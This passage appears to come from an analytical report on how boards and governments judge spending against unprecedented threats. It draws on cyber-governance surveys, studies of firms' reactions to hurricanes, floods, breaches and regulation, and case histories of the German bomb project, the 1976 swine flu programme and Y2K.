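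Leaders evidently can worry more about newer threats than familiar ones, but telling a pollster that the company is unprepared takes little effort. In the same survey, only 39 per cent of security, risk and operations leaders had fully formal plans for keeping the business running through a cyber incident, a precaution that would help against both old and new attacks.

BDO, another accounting and advisory firm, surveyed more than 200 directors of US companies in June, and they sounded more confident. Geller (2026), in *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness*, reports that 80 per cent said their board had "a clear governance framework" for overseeing AI adoption and cyber risk. Yet according to Jaeger (2026), in *BDO 2026 Board Survey*, directors expected keeping pace with AI and other new technology to be their biggest challenge. These answers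 are compatible because a board can be clear about which committee handles a threat while knowing very little about the threat itself.

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, took a harsher view. In November it warned that "idealistic but passive" boards acknowledged that security was important but did not pay for it (Shepherd, 2026, *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack*). It issued the warning alongside findings from its annual survey, published in September, that more than half of organisations were struggling to keep skilled security staff. Trouble keeping staff is weak evidence that a board is passive, since competitors may pay more.

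The surveys' findings on budgets also appear to conflict. The title of ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026) refers to falling budgets, while 84 per cent of the security and finance leaders in PwC's survey expected theirs to rise. Both could be right, because PwC asked about the future and the two organisations surveyed different people. A company might also spend more on AI tools and less on the team that runs them.

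Each sponsor has something to sell. PwC provides the outside security services it calls "essential", BDO advises boards, and ISACA trains and certifies the kind of staff it says companies should invest in. These interests give the sponsors a reason to ask about gaps and to put the widest ones in the headline, though they don't make the figures false. Opdenbusch and colleagues do not count consultancies' surveys of boards as sound research, because the firms have business interests and do not disclose their methods and data.

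The wording of a survey question can produce a gap by itself. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) asked roughly 600 directors of US public companies, "How can your board more effectively challenge management on corporate strategy?" PwC reported that 81 per cent of directors say their boards can do so more effectively, but the question had presupposed this. PwC also reported that 39 per cent of directors who wanted a colleague replaced gave insufficient expertise as the "primary reason", although they could tick any number of reasons.

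In a spring 2025 survey, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) found that 10 per cent of non-executive directors were strongly confident in the value of cyber security spending. It announced that the other 90 per cent "lack a measure of confidence", which groups fairly confident directors with those who have no confidence at all.

Directors look complacent in BDO's survey and sceptical in Gartner's, partly because BDO asked whether a framework existed and Gartner asked whether the money was well spent. A survey by Willis, an insurance broker, covered both subjects. Recamara (2026), in *Seven in 10 boards now build cyber into enterprise risk*, reports that 70 per cent of organisations included cyber security in board-level risk, but only 46 per cent felt their board understood whether the spending worked. Because both figures come from the same survey, the gap between having a process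 and trusting its results is probably real.

### The limits of asking leaders

People tend to judge their own organisation favourably. In the interviews by Moore and colleagues, 46 per cent of participants thought their organisation spent about the right amount on security, but only 7 per cent thought their peers did. If the participants are typical of one another's peers, many of them must be misjudging either their own organisation or their peers. Asking executives about their boards is a useful check on how directors see themselves. In PwC's *Board effectiveness*, a survey of executives, only 41 per cent rated their boards excellent or good, though executives have their own reasons to criticise the people who oversee them.

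Directors' recollections of what their boards discussed before 2001 are also unreliable, since even a specialist can misdate the start of a trend by a decade. Useem said in 2018 that no company had a chief risk officer ten or 15 years earlier, but GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, had appointed one in 1993.

Refusals are probably the hardest decisions to learn about from leaders' own accounts. A director who turned down protection against a threat has little reason to remember the request unless the attack came, so these accounts will include too many warnings that came true. Opdenbusch and colleagues recommend observing boards and following individual risks from discovery to repair, which would also record the requests that directors forget.

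### Remedies, and what anyone has tested

Participants in the British study disagreed about whether boards should rehearse their response to an attack. One executive said that boards that had done so "benefitted immensely". Others wanted directors to stay out of crisis management, and one non-executive director said that board members are the wrong people to take command in a disaster. Opdenbusch and colleagues think it is unrealistic for non-executive directors to take part in full simulations and would prefer them to agree on their roles in advance.

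Exercises are especially attractive for speculative threats because a board can rehearse something that has never happened. Few companies seem to be doing this for AI. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71 per cent of organisations had not run an exercise for responding to an AI incident. The only evidence so far that exercises improve a board's later decisions is testimony. Morgan Stanley's drills prepared staff to leave a building, which is a different skill from deciding what to fund. Studies using security games compared types of player but did not check whether playing changed what they did at work.

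There is more research on risk committees. Opdenbusch and colleagues recommend a dedicated cyber committee that includes the CISO, at least one non-executive director and people who handle the company's other risks. They cite earlier studies that favour specialised committees, but studies in this field mostly use information that companies publish, such as reported breaches and risk disclosures. Companies choose whether to have a committee, and some may create one in response to a breach. A committee may also find breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed, making a company with better oversight look less secure.

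Some boards have tried training. One CISO taught the company's directors about security so that they could ask harder questions, and the chair of an audit committee asked another CISO to write "a book on cyber". A CISO who trains the board also chooses which questions it learns to ask, so Opdenbusch and colleagues advise using other teachers as well. They cite no trial testing whether trained directors make better decisions. The EU's NIS2 directive now requires cyber security training for the management of many important organisations, which may eventually let researchers compare boards before and after.

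A board could instead recruit a director who already understands security. Participants were divided on this too, because such people are scarce, their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and the other directors might leave the whole subject to them. In PwC's survey of directors, 81 per cent called a candidate's fit with the board's culture very important, while 27 per cent said the same of specialised expertise in fields such as AI or cyber security. In the tabletop game, which is the closest thing to a test of whether such expertise helps, teams of security specialists had no clear advantage.

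Exercises and training would be fairly easy to test properly. An organisation that already runs them for many boards could randomly choose which boards go first. Researchers could then give all the directors the same set of funding requests about unprecedented attacks, and compare the questions they ask and the reasons they record. Some of the requests should describe threats too weak to justify the money, because training that only teaches directors to approve more spending would not improve their decisions.

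## What firms did after disasters and breaches

Company accounts, job advertisements and regulatory filings show what firms did, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. These records provide good evidence that managers react to nearby disasters even when their own risk has not changed, and that the reaction can fade within two years.

### Cash held after a near miss

A hurricane frightens managers at companies just outside its path, even though those companies suffer no damage. In *Do managers overreact to salient risks*, Dessaint and Matray (2017) used these near misses to separate a change in how managers see a risk from a change in the risk itself. Hurricanes suit this because they have struck the US mainland at a roughly constant rate since 1850, and a strike nearby does not make another more likely over the next two years.

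The researchers could not observe what managers believed, so they looked at cash, which companies hold partly as a cushion against sudden losses. For each of 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008, they sorted companies into three zones by the location of their headquarters:

- **Disaster zone:** counties where the hurricane caused deaths or damage.
- **Neighbourhood:** the five nearest unaffected counties to each affected one.
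- **Rest of the mainland:** everywhere else.

Companies in the disaster zone were paying for repairs and collecting insurance, so changes in their cash were a poor measure of their managers' fears. Dessaint and Matray instead compared companies near the disaster zone with those in the rest of the mainland, before and after each hurricane. This difference-in-differences design removes the effects of lasting differences between companies and of anything that affected all of them equally in the same quarter.

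Over the following year, neighbouring companies' cash holdings rose by 0.84 percentage points of total assets relative to those of distant companies. The gap peaked after two quarters at 1.16 points, or about $15 million, and disappeared within two years. For a while, the neighbouring companies also mentioned hurricane risk more often in their regulatory filings. They raised their cash holdings after a first and second near miss, but not after a third.

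To judge the size of the mistake, Dessaint and Matray estimated that a hurricane costs a company it hits about $14 million in market value and that a neighbouring company's chance of being hit was about 6 per cent. The expected loss was therefore about $840,000, far less than the $15 million of extra cash. This comparison probably exaggerates the mistake, because a company keeps its extra cash, unlike money spent on an insurance premium. The extra cash averaged $11 million over the year, which cost only about $400,000 to hold at the interest rates in the paper.

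Investors seemed to consider the cash wasteful. An extra dollar of cash normally added 72 cents to a company's market value, but it added 29 cents less at companies that had just had a near miss. The timing is also hard to defend, because the danger was the same before the hurricane, just after it and two years later. If the extra cash was worth holding just after the hurricane, it was worth holding at the other times too.

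Large companies reacted less. Dessaint and Matray attribute this partly to group decision-making, which they measured by counting the word "committee" in company filings. The measure is crude, but it gives some reason to think a board would be steadier than one alarmed executive.

### Flood insurance bought and dropped

Households show a similar pattern. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) found that purchases of US flood insurance jump after a large flood and then fall steadily back to their earlier level. At the peak, 9 per cent more homeowners in flooded communities had insurance than would have without the flood. The effect was no longer detectable after nine years.

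Prices do not explain the jump, because the federal government sets the premiums and does not raise them for a house that has flooded. Homeowners also already had information about the risk, since most communities had decades of flood records and public flood-risk maps.

Gallagher found that people also bought more flood insurance in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities. It was no larger when the two places had similar flood histories, although a flood in a similar place should have been more informative.

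Some of the decline in insurance may have come from people moving house. It was faster in growing communities, where many newcomers had never seen the flood. Companies also lose staff who remember a disaster, but two years is a short time for turnover to undo a decision.

The jump in insurance may have corrected an earlier mistake. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties in the United States have no flood insurance. If many of those owners should have it, dropping it later is the mistake. Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewed policies could keep people insured after their fear fades.

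A board could do something similar by committing money for a whole project while directors are still focused on the threat. If support for an eight-year replacement of encryption faded as quickly as the extra cash did, it would be gone after two years. The board would still need to set conditions for stopping the project, or it might keep funding an overreaction.

### Could the reaction be rational learning?

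A manager who has never thought about hurricanes might reasonably learn about the risk from one nearby. Dessaint and Matray tested this explanation by calculating how a careful learner would revise an estimate of that risk. If a manager initially put the chance of a hurricane at 6 per cent a year, give or take 3 points, a hurricane should raise the estimate to about 7.5 per cent. A quiet year afterwards should lower it only slightly, to 7.41 per cent.

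At that rate, half of the increase would remain after 8.3 years without a hurricane. A full return would take about 17 years, because a 6 per cent annual risk implies one hurricane in that time, but the companies' cash returned to its old level in 21 months.

The study also covered 1,191 companies in parts of the United States where people often feel earthquakes. These companies too temporarily held more cash after 11 extremely violent earthquakes abroad. Those earthquakes gave no information about the chance of one in California, and they were too far away to affect most local business.

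People who forget older events can still be learning, in a limited sense, from recent ones. Gallagher found that a model in which homeowners used the full 50-year flood record could not reproduce the pattern of insurance purchases, while one in which they gave recent floods more weight could. For planning, it makes little difference whether a board has exaggerated a recent event or forgotten older ones, since its spending will follow recent events either way.

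Another rational explanation is harder to rule out. A near miss may prompt managers to check their emergency plans, find gaps and hold extra cash until they have fixed them. That would explain why the increase was temporary, and perhaps why managers did not react to a third hurricane. A foreign earthquake could prompt the same checks. Investors placed a low value on the extra cash, which is evidence against this explanation, but they may not have known that managers were fixing gaps in their plans.

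Overall, the evidence suggests that firms overreact to hurricanes, but reacting to another firm's misfortune is not always a mistake. Unlike hurricanes, criminals can learn from a successful attack on one firm and use the same method on the next.

### After a breach at another company

Companies react to their own breaches. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) matched reported breaches with online job advertisements. Breached companies became about two percentage points more likely to advertise security jobs, and the effect was strongest three months after the announcement. They also became about two points more likely to advertise for lawyers and public relations staff, who deal with the consequences of a breach rather than its cause. When a breach attracted a lot of news coverage and online searches, hiring shifted towards security.

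Other companies react too, sometimes only by saving money. Garg (2020), in *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings*, found that attacked companies raised their cash from 23 per cent of assets to nearly 27 per cent and kept it high for years. Companies in the same industry and area also increased theirs. Cash can pay for lawyers and repairs after an attack, but it does not prevent one.

*The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance* (Ashraf, 2022) provides better evidence of real improvement. After a breach at a similar company, companies that had not been breached later reported fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls, the checks that keep financial reports reliable. The result held even when only weaknesses in computer systems were counted. Ashraf also found that these companies were more likely to have a cyber security expert in top management.

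Companies may have reported fewer weaknesses because they had fixed more problems or because they had looked less carefully. Research on auditors gives some support to the first explanation. According to *Fortifying the nonbreached*, auditors who had seen a breach at one client were more likely to report weaknesses at others, and many of the companies they criticised later suffered breaches. When these auditors found nothing wrong, later breaches were less common. Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, likewise found fewer breaches among the clients of auditors who had improved their testing of computer controls, in some cases after learning from another client's breach. The auditors appear to have learned something useful, but there is less reason to think so of the companies that saved cash after a foreign earthquake.

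Boards may react by looking for new directors. *Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills*, a doctoral thesis, found that companies became more likely to appoint directors with IT skills after the breach at Target, an American retailer, but not after the later breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. The thesis attributes the difference to a shortage of candidates, since the IT-skilled directors whom companies did appoint had less experience and received higher pay. Boards that wait for a famous attack before recruiting may therefore face more competition for these candidates.

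### Spending before a breach or after it

*Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) bears on the wait-and-see strategy. It compared security investments that organisations made before a breach, which it called proactive, with those they made in response to one, which it called reactive.

The study covered 2,386 American healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009 and used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how different factors affect the chance of a breach at any given time among organisations that have not yet had one. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data* (Johnson, 2013) reports that proactive investments were associated with lower failure rates than reactive ones and were more cost-effective. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary of the paper, they were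 also associated with smaller breaches and lower costs for notifying the people affected.

These results are evidence against waiting, but they do not prove that early spending caused the difference. Reactive spenders invested after a breach, so their security may have been worse from the start. Well-run hospitals may also both invest early and avoid breaches for other reasons, such as careful staff.

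The hospitals that spent early also knew what they were guarding against, because other hospitals had already lost patient data. A company preparing for an attack that nobody has seen could easily buy the wrong protection. The study is therefore stronger evidence for acting before a company's own first breach than for acting before any company has been breached.

### When regulators force the issue

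Proactive spending helped less when outside pressure prompted it. A hospital that buys protection to satisfy a regulator may choose whatever the rules list without studying its own weaknesses. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguish between hospitals that adopt security substantively and those that adopt it symbolically. Bana and colleagues illustrate the difference with a house that has a burglar alarm and one that has only the alarm company's sticker.

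Regulation could still reduce breaches overall. If a rule made each security purchase half as effective but led three times as many hospitals to buy, total protection would rise. According to the Temple University summary, outside requirements did not reduce what organisations learned from their own failures.

Regulation can also get a board's attention before any harm occurs. In 2016 the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue and covers American companies with users in the EU. Klein, Manini and Shi (2021), in *Across the Pond*, compared the annual statements that more than 2,000 American companies sent to shareholders in the year before the law's final negotiations began with those sent in the year after its adoption.

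| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Board discusses cyber risk | 10.70% | 23.12% |
| Board or a committee has explicit responsibility for it | 8.93% | 17.30% |

Boards also added directors with technical expertise. The changes were smaller in healthcare, which already had data security rules and served as the comparison group. Companies whose boards changed most had fewer attacks and breaches from 2017 to 2019.

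It is less certain that the law caused all this. Companies with more European business did not react more strongly, although they had the most to lose. Klein and colleagues see this as a sign that the law's influence spread beyond Europe, but it would also fit a general rise in concern about hacking. They accept that prominent attacks probably contributed. The comparison with healthcare companies is informative only if their boards would have changed at the same pace as other boards without the law. Some healthcare boards may have acted sooner, because the breach at the health insurer Anthem became public in early 2015, during the "before" year. Shareholder statements also show only what boards chose to disclose, so some of the increase may come from boards disclosing more rather than discussing more.

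Even so, many boards acted before May 2018, when the law took effect and fines became possible. This is the closest example in these studies of preparing for a harm with no precedent. Unlike with a speculative threat, though, directors knew the date, the maximum fine and who would impose it.

All the other studies begin with an event that had already happened, so we can only infer that boards neglect threats when no such event has reminded them. A difference-in-differences study also compares companies close to an event with companies far from it, so it would find no effect if the first attack of a new kind alarmed every company equally.

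Stronger enforcement changed both hiring and what boards told shareholders. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2023) examines two legal changes in Britain. From 2015, the data protection regulator no longer had to prove substantial damage or distress before issuing certain fines. In 2018, the maximum fine rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

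In the industries most exposed to enforcement, the share of job advertisements asking for security skills rose by 26 per cent after the first change and by 52 per cent after the second, relative to less exposed industries. Companies with plenty of cash increased their demand for these skills most, so the cash that companies set aside after a breach elsewhere may eventually help pay for protection.

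The rules also lowered the rate at which new companies entered the exposed industries by up to 12 per cent, and raised the rate at which existing ones left by up to 13 per cent. A government that used similar fines to make companies prepare for a speculative threat could drive out existing companies and deter new ones even if the threat never came.

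## Three cases in which leaders acted before the threat appeared

Case histories can show what leaders do before a threat appears, although few concern a company acting alone. Between 1939 and 2000, governments and companies spent heavily to prepare for a German atomic bomb, a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and a worldwide breakdown of computers. None of these disasters happened, but concluding from that alone that the leaders wasted their money would be outcome bias.

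### A German atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

Chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938 that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split other atoms, the reaction would spread rapidly through a lump of uranium and cause an enormous explosion. The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd had already thought of such a chain reaction and secretly patented it in 1934. He had left Germany after Hitler came to power, and he feared that German scientists would build a bomb first.

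Szilárd first urged other physicists not to publish results that might help Germany. Katja Grace studied this campaign for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was looking for lessons about AI, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings. Szilárd kept many sensitive results out of print, but the effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing a paper on how many neutrons a splitting atom releases. That paper led several governments to start weapons programmes. Grace concludes that Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Secrecy required few resources, but it worked only while every laboratory with similar results cooperated.

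Szilárd also persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Franklin Roosevelt, in a letter dated 2 August 1939, that Germany might be working on a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, Einstein also asked the government in the letter to support a large experiment to find out whether a chain reaction was possible. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, whose first grant was about $6,000. This small sum suited the evidence. Smyth reports in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the project, that experiments in the spring of 1940 had neither proved nor disproved that a chain reaction would work.

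Historians disagree about how much the letter achieved. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits it with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Grace found that the uranium committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration, and the dates support this. In the spring of 1941, more than a year and a half after the letter, Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* still recommended only six months of more intensive research.

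The scale of the effort changed after a British group, the MAUD Committee, reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, would fit in existing aircraft, and could be ready in about two years. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the report was so influential because it contained specific plans from scientists whom Roosevelt and his advisers trusted. Parts of the plans were wrong. For example, the British dismissed plutonium, which the Americans later used in one of the two bombs they dropped on Japan.

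The British had little evidence that Germany was building a bomb. They knew it had gone to some trouble to obtain heavy water, which is useful in nuclear research, but they had come to doubt that heavy water would help anyone make a weapon soon. The report, whose text the Nuclear Museum reproduces, argued instead that any capable physicist would probably think of the same methods. There was no historical precedent to cite, so the case depended on the physics and on the assumption that the Germans were equally competent.

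This changed the mind of James Conant, a chemist who advised the government on weapons research and had wanted to shelve the uranium work until after the war. In September 1941, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014), he said that the new plans were for a definite weapon and that "we must do it first". Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, had the British figures checked. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, he asked a committee under Arthur Compton to work out how much uranium a bomb would need and how destructive it would be. The committee agreed that a bomb was feasible, and Bush sent its report to Roosevelt in November.

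American fears of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as scientists were moving from research to production. In June, Compton warned Bush that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Wellerstein (2015) notes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped him argue for expanding his own programme.

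Compton was right about what the Germans knew. But at about the same time, they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody was likely to build one during the war, so they gave it a low priority. Leaders who assume that an opponent knows what they know can still be wrong about what the opponent will do with that knowledge.

Evidence against a German bomb accumulated slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Agents could easily track the movements of Werner Heisenberg, its leading physicist, and saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while reports of German uranium supplies remained unexplained. In November 1944 an Allied team that followed the armies into Europe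 examined documents, laboratories and river water, and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

By that time the project had a different purpose. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos once he realised that there was no race with Germany, told Makhijani that the scientists had never thought of using the bomb against Japan. In his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* of April 1945, Groves described the bomb as a way to win the war sooner and save American lives. The project cost about $2 billion.

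Given what they knew in 1941, the Americans were probably right to guard against a German bomb. Whether they were right to drop the bombs on Japan is a separate question. The mechanism was credible, the possible loss was enormous, and a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would have needed years to catch up. By 1944, the case for continuing on those grounds was much weaker. Hansson's test of whether the opposite effect is equally plausible also applies, because the protection was itself a new weapon that other countries would want.

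### Swine influenza, 1976

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey. One sick recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Scientists at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had swine influenza, which had hardly ever spread between people since the 1920s. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, uses documents and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

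Investigators eventually counted 13 sick recruits at Fort Dix and estimated from blood tests that as many as 500 had caught the virus. They traced every other human case they found, in America or abroad, to pigs. Specialists were still worried because they believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. People under 50 had no immunity to the Fort Dix virus. Its surface proteins also differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading experts assumed that such a change always brought a pandemic.

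Some experts also believed that pandemics came in regular cycles. Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent influenza researcher, wrote in the *New York Times* that they had arrived in 1946, 1957 and 1968, 11 years apart, and warned of another soon. Two equal intervals are very little evidence for a cycle, and Kilbourne partly acknowledged this by calling his reading "perhaps simplistic".

There were also reasons for calm. The virus had been mild when doctors last saw it in people, in the 1920s, and they now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many of the victims in 1918. Even at Fort Dix, most of the flu was of the ordinary kind. When the CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not tell one another their figures. The threat then sounded more certain as it passed from one official to the next:

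| Date in March | Source | Description of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most of the CDC's advisers, in private | A 2 to 20 per cent chance of a pandemic |
| 13 | Memo by David Sencer, director of the CDC | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 | Note from David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 22 | Briefing for President Gerald Ford | A pandemic is possible, with probability "unknown" |

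Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that an "unknown" probability had to mean more than zero, and that this was enough to justify acting. He argued that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the chance had been only 2 or 5 per cent and not worth the money. Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, would not give Ford a number either, although he once suggested odds of "one to 99". Cooper and Sencer were proud of refusing. Neustadt and Fineberg explain that many doctors considered it unprofessional to put a number on a judgement without laboratory evidence to support it.

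The comparison with 1918 combined two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly. Mathews gave Ford a new history of the 1918 pandemic, which could help him imagine the second danger but not estimate the likelihood of either. If the virus had a 2 per cent chance of spreading and, once it spread, a 2 per cent chance of being as severe as in 1918, the probability of another 1918 was 1 in 2,500. If both chances were 20 per cent, it was 1 in 25. Assuming a million deaths in such a pandemic, the expected number of deaths was 400 in the first case and 40,000 in the second.

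Ford never saw such a calculation. Even the lower figure might have justified the $135 million he asked Congress for, or about $340,000 per expected death if the vaccine prevented them all. The case for spending it is stronger because a milder pandemic would also have killed people. The missing probability therefore mattered less to the decision to make a vaccine than to the decision to give it to everybody before a second outbreak.

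Sencer had tied the decision to produce the vaccine to the decision to vaccinate the public. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and were about to lose their egg supply, so they needed an answer within two weeks. That deadline did not apply to mass vaccination. At the March meeting, Russell Alexander asked when officials would stop preparing to vaccinate and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. CDC staff had already rejected a stockpile because air travellers could spread the virus across the country within days, while the vaccine took two weeks to work. Neustadt and May later built Alexander's question about what evidence would change people's minds into their procedure.

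Ford's aides felt they had little choice. According to *Ford Announces*, the book's chapter on the president's decision, one called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head", thinking it would leak if Ford rejected it. The aides warned Ford that he could not win politically, whether or not a pandemic came. But no one warned him about serious side effects, children's doses or the manufacturers' insurance, all of which later caused trouble.

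Ford wanted to hear from scientists himself, so on 24 March his staff gathered a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, rival developers of polio vaccines. The group did not include Alexander. Ford asked for a show of hands, and everyone voted to go ahead. He then asked for objections and heard none, though one expert later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real. Several of those present wrongly thought that Ford had already decided and was using them, which may have discouraged them from speaking. Ford announced the programme straight afterwards, with Salk and Sabin beside him.

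Vaccination began on 1 October. The manufacturers had refused to release the vaccine until the government took on their legal liability. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received it, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Doctors had found only one new case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

A doctor in Minnesota then reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is sometimes fatal. More reports followed, and officials suspended the programme on 16 December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* later counted 532 patients with the syndrome who had recently been vaccinated. It estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies about 400 extra cases. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* gives a reported total of 25 deaths.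 A review by the National Academies concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link between the vaccine and the syndrome in adults.

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have made the vaccine but waited for a trigger before using it, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. They criticize officials for deciding more than they had to in March and for never writing down the assumptions that would have let them reconsider, but they do not object to acting early. By October, six months had passed without another outbreak, but Ford had no agreed standard for judging whether that was long enough.

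Sencer and J. Donald Millar, who had helped to run the programme, later defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that when lives are at stake, "it is better to err on the side of ...". The programme directly cost $137 million, less than $500 million in 2006 money, which was tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic. They also point out that in 1918 an army camp had an outbreak in April, months before the disease spread widely in late summer, so a quiet summer in 1976 did not prove that the danger had passed.

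They concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate". They are less convincing when they say that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff raised it with the White House. The second fact in Sencer's own memo, which Neustadt and Fineberg reprint, is the number of Americans killed in 1918–19.

The dispute over the trigger depends on how quickly the country could have vaccinated people after a second outbreak. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that two months would have been enough. But by Sencer and Millar's count, the programme took ten weeks to reach 45 million people, and at that rate it would have needed most of a year to reach 200 million. After a second outbreak, frightened people would have queued sooner and clinics would have worked harder, but vaccination would probably not have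 gone four or five times as fast. Waiting for a trigger would therefore have led to some deaths if the virus had returned, but it would have avoided nearly all the vaccine injuries in the much more likely case that it did not.

Califano removed Sencer as head of the CDC in February 1977, saying that the agency needed new leadership after ten years. Many public health professionals believed that Sencer was being punished because the pandemic had not come. Officials who share that belief have a reason to avoid early action next time, even when it is justified.

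### The year 2000 computer problem

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. In 2000, for example, a program calculating interest on a loan from 1995 could compute the loan's age as minus 95 years. Everyone knew when the fault would matter most, but not how many important systems would fail or how far the damage would spread.

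Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer engineer, recalls raising the Y2K problem as a new employee at IBM in 1977. His managers told him to relax because it was 23 years away. In 1993 he published a three-page warning called "Doomsday 2000", and he later testified to the US Congress and the Canadian parliament. He also ran a website that listed consultants and sold advertising, so he had some financial interest in the alarm.

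Boards could not keep postponing work on the year 2000 problem because the date was fixed, and regulators gave them further reasons to act. In 1998 the US Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies to disclose their readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans if the problem might materially affect them. Directors therefore had to approve a public statement about old software that they might otherwise never have discussed. Bank supervisors also inspected repairs, and auditors asked about them.

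The economist John Quiggin (2005) puts more weight on blame. In *The Y2K scare*, he argues that a manager who proposed fixing systems only when they failed would have gained little if all went well and might have lost everything if it did not. American juries had little sympathy for organisations that ignored a known risk, however unlikely, while nobody expected to be sued for spending too much. If nothing went wrong, anyone who had recommended full repairs could say the repairs had prevented failures.

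Quiggin uses this to explain why English-speaking countries, where negligence lawsuits are more common, reacted most strongly. He acknowledges that news and ideas also travelled faster among these countries, so their legal systems may not have been the main cause. He did not interview directors or compare firms with different legal risks. Still, his explanation fits the evidence that American boards paid more attention to cyber risk after the EU adopted large fines.

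De Jager first estimated the worldwide cost at $50 billion to $70 billion, and later estimates were generally between $200 billion and $600 billion. Quiggin cites a figure of up to $500 billion, including A$12 billion in Australia. He suspected that the Australian figure was too high, because the federal government had been unusually thorough yet had spent only about A$540 million. Companies also replaced old equipment during the repairs, and it is hard to say how much they would have replaced anyway.

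Very little broke on the day itself. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions an American spy satellite that stopped working for a few days. The worst failure Quiggin found in Australia and New Zealand during the first hour was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. But a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and staff did not discover the mistake until May.

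Most people who had worked on the repairs believed they had prevented a disaster. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, said that without the work of the final two years "the world as we knew it would end". The economist W. Brian Arthur made the same point in *The last word on Y2K* with a parable about a medieval town that pays rat preventers, sees no rats and then complains that it has wasted its money. The parable illustrates the preparedness paradox, but the town would also have seen no rats if the threat had been a false alarm.

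Quiggin looked for places that had done little to prepare for the year 2000 date fault. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and a British organisation advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Millions of small businesses in the United States had also done little. Italy and the small businesses had few reported problems. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent specifically on the date fault was wasted.

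Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that International Data Corporation, a market research company, estimated worldwide overspending at $70 billion. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, defended the repairs, objecting that the company had looked at countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology. That may be fair for those countries, but Quiggin's example of Italy is harder to dismiss, because Italian companies used computers everywhere. Quiggin adds that countries with older computers should have suffered more, because old programs were the most likely to contain the fault.

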